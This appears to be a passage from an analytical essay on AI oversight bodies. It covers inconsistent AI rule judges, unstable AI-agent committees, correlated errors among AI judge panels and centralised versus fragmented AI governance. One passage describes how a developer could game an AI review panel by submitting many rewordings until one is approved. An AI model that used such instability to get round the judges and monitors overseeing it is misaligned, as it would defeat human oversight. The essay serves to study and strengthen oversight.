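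Any judge that makes occasional mistakes would show some of this growth. If a judge wrongly reported a violation 1% of the time on each rule, independently, 57 separate readings would produce at least one false alarm in 44% of innocent scenarios. But the shifts that Liao and colleagues found were mostly in one direction. When the other rules were present, the violation rate changed significantly for 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the model, and it nearly always fell. All six models became more lenient about a rule against pursuing goals other than the ones the system was given. The models almost never contradicted themselves within a single reading of the full set, so an inspector who looked at one verdict would see nothing wrong.

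The remedies helped only in part. Making the judge answer on every rule before giving its overall verdict improved three models and made two worse. Training one model to match its own rule-by-rule judgments cut its inconsistency from 70.9% to 37.5%. In a third remedy, an AI system rewrote the rules to state which ones take priority and where exemptions apply. The two best rewrites made 18% and 21% of scenarios consistent, while 4% became inconsistent.

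A multi-stakeholder body often debates and adopts its rules one at a time, and delegates judge each rule by what it means in that debate. If an AI judge then enforces the whole code, a prohibition that civil society fought for might weaken when the judge reads it alongside 56 other rules, although nobody voted to weaken it. This is an extrapolation, since Liao and colleagues did not test rules from a committee or how the inconsistency affects a model trained on the verdicts. A body could check for the problem by running its draft code through the same comparison before adopting it.

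It should also state which rules take priority, though this may be hard to agree on. One majority might put safety above privacy, another privacy above openness, and a third openness above safety. The body would then need to resolve this cycle (Condorcet's paradox) before it could give the judge a consistent order.

### Overseers that consult panels of AI models

An oversight body with too many cases might ask a panel of AI models to discuss each one and recommend a decision. *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions* (Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim, 2026) tested how stable such recommendations are. Committees of five AI agents discussed each of 12 policy questions, two of them on AI governance, for 20 rounds and chose among three options.

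In the cleanest version, the researchers removed all randomness, so identical runs gave identical results. They then wrote each question in 20 ways, keeping its facts and options the same. Ten were rewordings and nine changed only the formatting. The committees' positions still drifted apart over the rounds, and the committees often reached different decisions. When the agents judged separately, without discussion, their decisions were usually less sensitive to these changes, so discussion seems to have magnified small differences that were already there.

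The researchers also repeated identical runs on commercial models, with the setting that is supposed to minimise randomness. For one health question, the measured rates of divergence imply that the average distance between runs grew by these factors from round 3 to round 20:

| | No assigned roles | Assigned roles |
|---|---|---|
| Five copies of one model | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Mixed models | 5.0 | 2.4 |

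Mixing models or giving them roles, such as chair or defender of rights, made the committee less stable. Doing both was no worse than assigning roles alone. Showing agents only the last three arguments instead of the last fifteen reduced divergence in all four scenarios tested.

Shimao and colleagues don't claim that every AI committee behaves like this. They used small or now outdated models, and they measured the stability of decisions, not their quality. But a body that relies on an AI panel should test it in the same way, because this kind of instability is easy to exploit. Suppose a developer could run the panel privately, and each wording of its application had an independent 20% chance of approval. If it tried ten wordings, the chance of at least one approval would be 89%. The body could protect itself by generating many wordings of its own and treating a case as undecided if the recommendations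 differed.

AI panels can also lose evidence during discussion. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) took cases that a model had judged correctly when given all the facts, and had several AI agents discuss them. The group reached the wrong judgment in 19.2% of these cases. Because the experiment started from correct judgments, this figure counts the errors that discussion introduced but not any it might have corrected. The agents' final majority also tended to match the underlying model's direct answer, so the debate may add little. A human oversight body that receives only the panel's conclusion could not tell which facts had been lost.

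### Who answers for a ruling that most members opposed?

A release panel that votes on the charter's two conditions, with its delegates split as they originally were, orders a delay that two of the three oppose. Suppose the delay was a mistake and ruins the developer. The company's delegate can say he opposed it because he trusted the safeguards, and the civil-society delegate can say she opposed it because she doubted the danger. But the delay required both his vote on harm and her vote on safeguards. The government's delegate did want the delay, but she can reply that a colleague agreed with each of her findings.

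The excuses are no better if the panel votes only on the delay, allows the release, and the model then causes a disaster. The two delegates who voted for release each had a reason that a majority of the panel rejected. When evaluators and governments control different questions, they can commit a body to a stop that no member wanted. The examples prove that such outcomes are possible, but whether people on real AI bodies escape blame in this way is conjecture.

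List and Pettit argue in *Group Agency* that we should be prepared to hold the group itself responsible, because otherwise people could organise themselves so that they cause harm together and nobody fully answers for it. On their account, a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the merits of the options, and controls which one it takes. List adds that moral agency requires more than agency alone, though he thinks some corporate bodies can be moral agents.

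The release panel faces significant choices, and it has control if developers obey its orders. Incoherence undermines the remaining condition for holding it responsible. If the panel's record shows both that a model needed to be delayed and that it didn't, a critic can't say which decision would go against the panel's better judgment. For a body that merely counts votes, responsibility then falls on the members, who have the excuses just described, and on the people who wrote the charter. The charter's writers deserve more attention than they usually get, since they could have foreseen the split and provided a way to resolve it.

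Holding the panel responsible doesn't remove its members' own responsibility. List notes that serious disagreements within a group can affect how far each member is responsible for what it does. A delegate who openly opposed a ruling and explained why is presumably less responsible for it than one who misreported an estimate to bring it about. To tell them apart, an outsider would need to know how each member voted on each question and what they said about it. Publishing this would help, but might also expose delegates to more pressure from the organisations that sent them.

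In practice, an oversight body may also have no money to compensate anyone. When developers use autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings, List wants regulators to require either that the systems be capable of moral agency or that an arrangement transfer liability to someone else. Transferring liability could also work for committees. The organisations that appoint delegates could agree in advance how to share the cost of a wrongful ruling, however their own delegates voted. Some would refuse to join on those terms, but those that joined would have a strong reason to care whether the body's judgments were consistent.

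### The case for a less coherent overseer

We can demand too much coherence from an overseer. In *Constructivist and Ecological Modeling of Group Rationality* (2012), the philosopher Gerald Gaus criticises List and Pettit for treating the discursive dilemma as a primary challenge to group rationality. He calls their approach constructivist because they look for procedures that will make a group reason well, and contrasts it with an ecological approach, on which the rationality a group needs depends on its context. An advisory council that several other bodies check might do well with procedures that would be reckless for the only body able to stop a release.

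List and Pettit's theory allows for a reply, because it doesn't prescribe one procedure for all groups. Gaus himself describes their support for premise-based decisions as qualified. Context can determine how a group should reach its judgments and which questions it needs to answer at all. But a group that makes commitments to outsiders and expects them to rely on its word has to keep those commitments consistent in any context, because people can't rely on contradictory commitments. On this reading, the disagreement is mainly about how many of a body's judgments outsiders rely on. If a council publishes a range of advice, outsiders may rely on very few of its judgments.

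Consistency also doesn't guarantee truth. Goldman (2004), in *Group Knowledge Versus Group Rationality*, prefers to judge social practices by their effect on what people know. By that standard, a consistent body can do worse than an inconsistent one, even though a contradiction guarantees at least one mistake. Suppose neither of the charter's conditions holds. In the original split, the panel's majorities wrongly accept both conditions but rightly reject the delay. A premise-based rule removes the contradiction by making the panel accept the delay too, so it is wrong about all three.

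Several overseers who disagree may notice more problems than a single overseer that never contradicts itself. Suppose an overseer has a 70% chance of spotting a serious flaw in a model and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm about a safe one. If three such overseers work independently, the chance that at least one spots the flaw rises to 97%, but the chance that at least one raises a false alarm about a safe model also rises, to 27%.

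Having more overseers helps less if they share a blind spot. If they all rely on the same misleading tests, adding more overseers hardly helps, and the same is true of adding members to a panel.

Shared blind spots are a particular problem for overseers that use AI. If *n* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, a standard formula gives the number of independent judges who would provide as much information:

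effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on how the meanings of two sentences relate. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be equivalent to more than about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best member clearly beat the panel. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy that the panel lost through correlated errors.

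Using stronger models does not remove the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten judges, made by giving each of five smaller models two kinds of prompt, and found that they were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three more advanced models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were right 91% to 93% of the time on one test, but they made the same mistakes 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Adding weaker models to a group of advanced ones made it equivalent to 3.8 independent judges instead of 1.9, but the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three advanced models alone. An overseer that wants a second opinion should therefore check whether the second judge makes different mistakes, as well as whether it comes from a different company.

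### One overseer or several?

The same question arises about whole institutions. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew on the history of trade, environmental and other international bodies to ask whether one global institution should govern AI. They call the alternative fragmentation, meaning a patchwork of institutions with different members and rules.

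A patchwork of institutions can contradict itself even if each institution is consistent. The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, encouraged industry to replace ozone-destroying chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases that climate negotiators were trying to reduce. Governments took decades to amend the treaty. Cihon and colleagues note that a central institution can reduce such conflicts, and that it spares poorer countries and charities the cost of attending meetings all over the world.

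But a central institution is slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries negotiated a 26% cut in tariffs in eight months. The round of trade talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to agree a 38% cut among 125 parties. An institution designed for this year's AI models might not open until developers had moved on to something else. It may also have to choose between strict rules and wide membership, since powerful states can refuse to join. If it fails, nothing may be available to replace it. An ineffective institution that survives can also block better efforts. Cihon and colleagues warn that locking in a badly designed body could be "a fate worse than fragmentation".

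They find that an industry can gain control of its regulator, known as capture, whether there is one institution or many. A single institution gives lobbyists one target, but when there are many, only the powerful can afford to send people to every meeting. The risk also depends on how the institutions' decisions combine. Suppose a developer has a 20% chance of capturing any one body, independently of the others. If one body decides, the developer's chance of success is 20%. If three bodies must all approve a release, the developer has to capture all three, and its chance falls to 0.8%. If approval from any one of the three is enough, its chance rises to 49%.

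The last arrangement invites forum shopping, where a party takes its case to whichever institution suits it best. Forum shopping isn't always harmful. Campaigners frustrated by slow talks on landmines moved to a new forum and obtained a treaty banning the weapons. In a follow-up article, Cihon, Maas and Kemp again conclude that much depends on design. A central body might deter forum shopping and coordinate policy, but separate institutions might also learn to organise themselves.

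The first paper predicted that fragmentation would persist for the time being, and in late 2026 EU, UN and company bodies still work separately. It suggested monitoring whether the institutions' rules contradict one another, whether the institutions cooperate, and whether they fill gaps in coverage. Software could compare their published texts for contradictions, but AI evaluators have disagreed about a single company's rules, which suggests that people should check the results.

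### Which tasks need coherence?

An overseer most needs to be coherent when it orders a developer to stop. If it tells the developer both to release a model and to hold it back, the developer gets to decide. If the developer has to fix something and not just wait, the findings behind the order need to be coherent too.

Thresholds need to be consistent with one another and stable over time, because developers plan around them and other people apply them. Some are easy to keep consistent. Suppose the release panel sets one level of risk at which a developer must report a model and a higher one at which it must stop work. If every delegate puts the first level below the second, the panel's medians will be in that order too, and no delegate can gain by exaggerating. Problems arise when a threshold depends on several estimates at once, as one for expected harm does. The charter should then specify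 in advance which estimates count as the premises.

A body needs much less agreement to gather evidence than to give orders, because a developer can answer two requests for information but can't obey two conflicting orders. The body can therefore let a minority of its members ask for evidence, as the EU's scientific panel does. These requests make extra work for developers, so there has to be some limit on them.

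This suggests giving several overseers the power to start an investigation and one body the power to stop a release. In the example of three independent overseers, investigating 27% of safe models might be acceptable if it catches 97% of serious flaws, but blocking that many safe models probably would not be. The body with the power to stop a release could then examine the alarms together, with a record and a procedure for resolving conflicts.

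Members don't need to be consistent with one another to air objections, and imposing consistency would destroy information. If the civil-society delegate thinks the safeguards are weak and the company's delegate thinks they are strong, a document that reports both opinions is more useful than a compromise that neither believes. Members should ideally write down their views before discussing them, so that a fact noticed by only one person isn't lost on the way to a consensus. Readers also need to be able to tell an objection from a ruling. If the panel clears a model and attaches the civil-society delegate's warning about its safeguards, the developer needs to know whether the warning is a condition of the release or only the opinion of an outvoted member.
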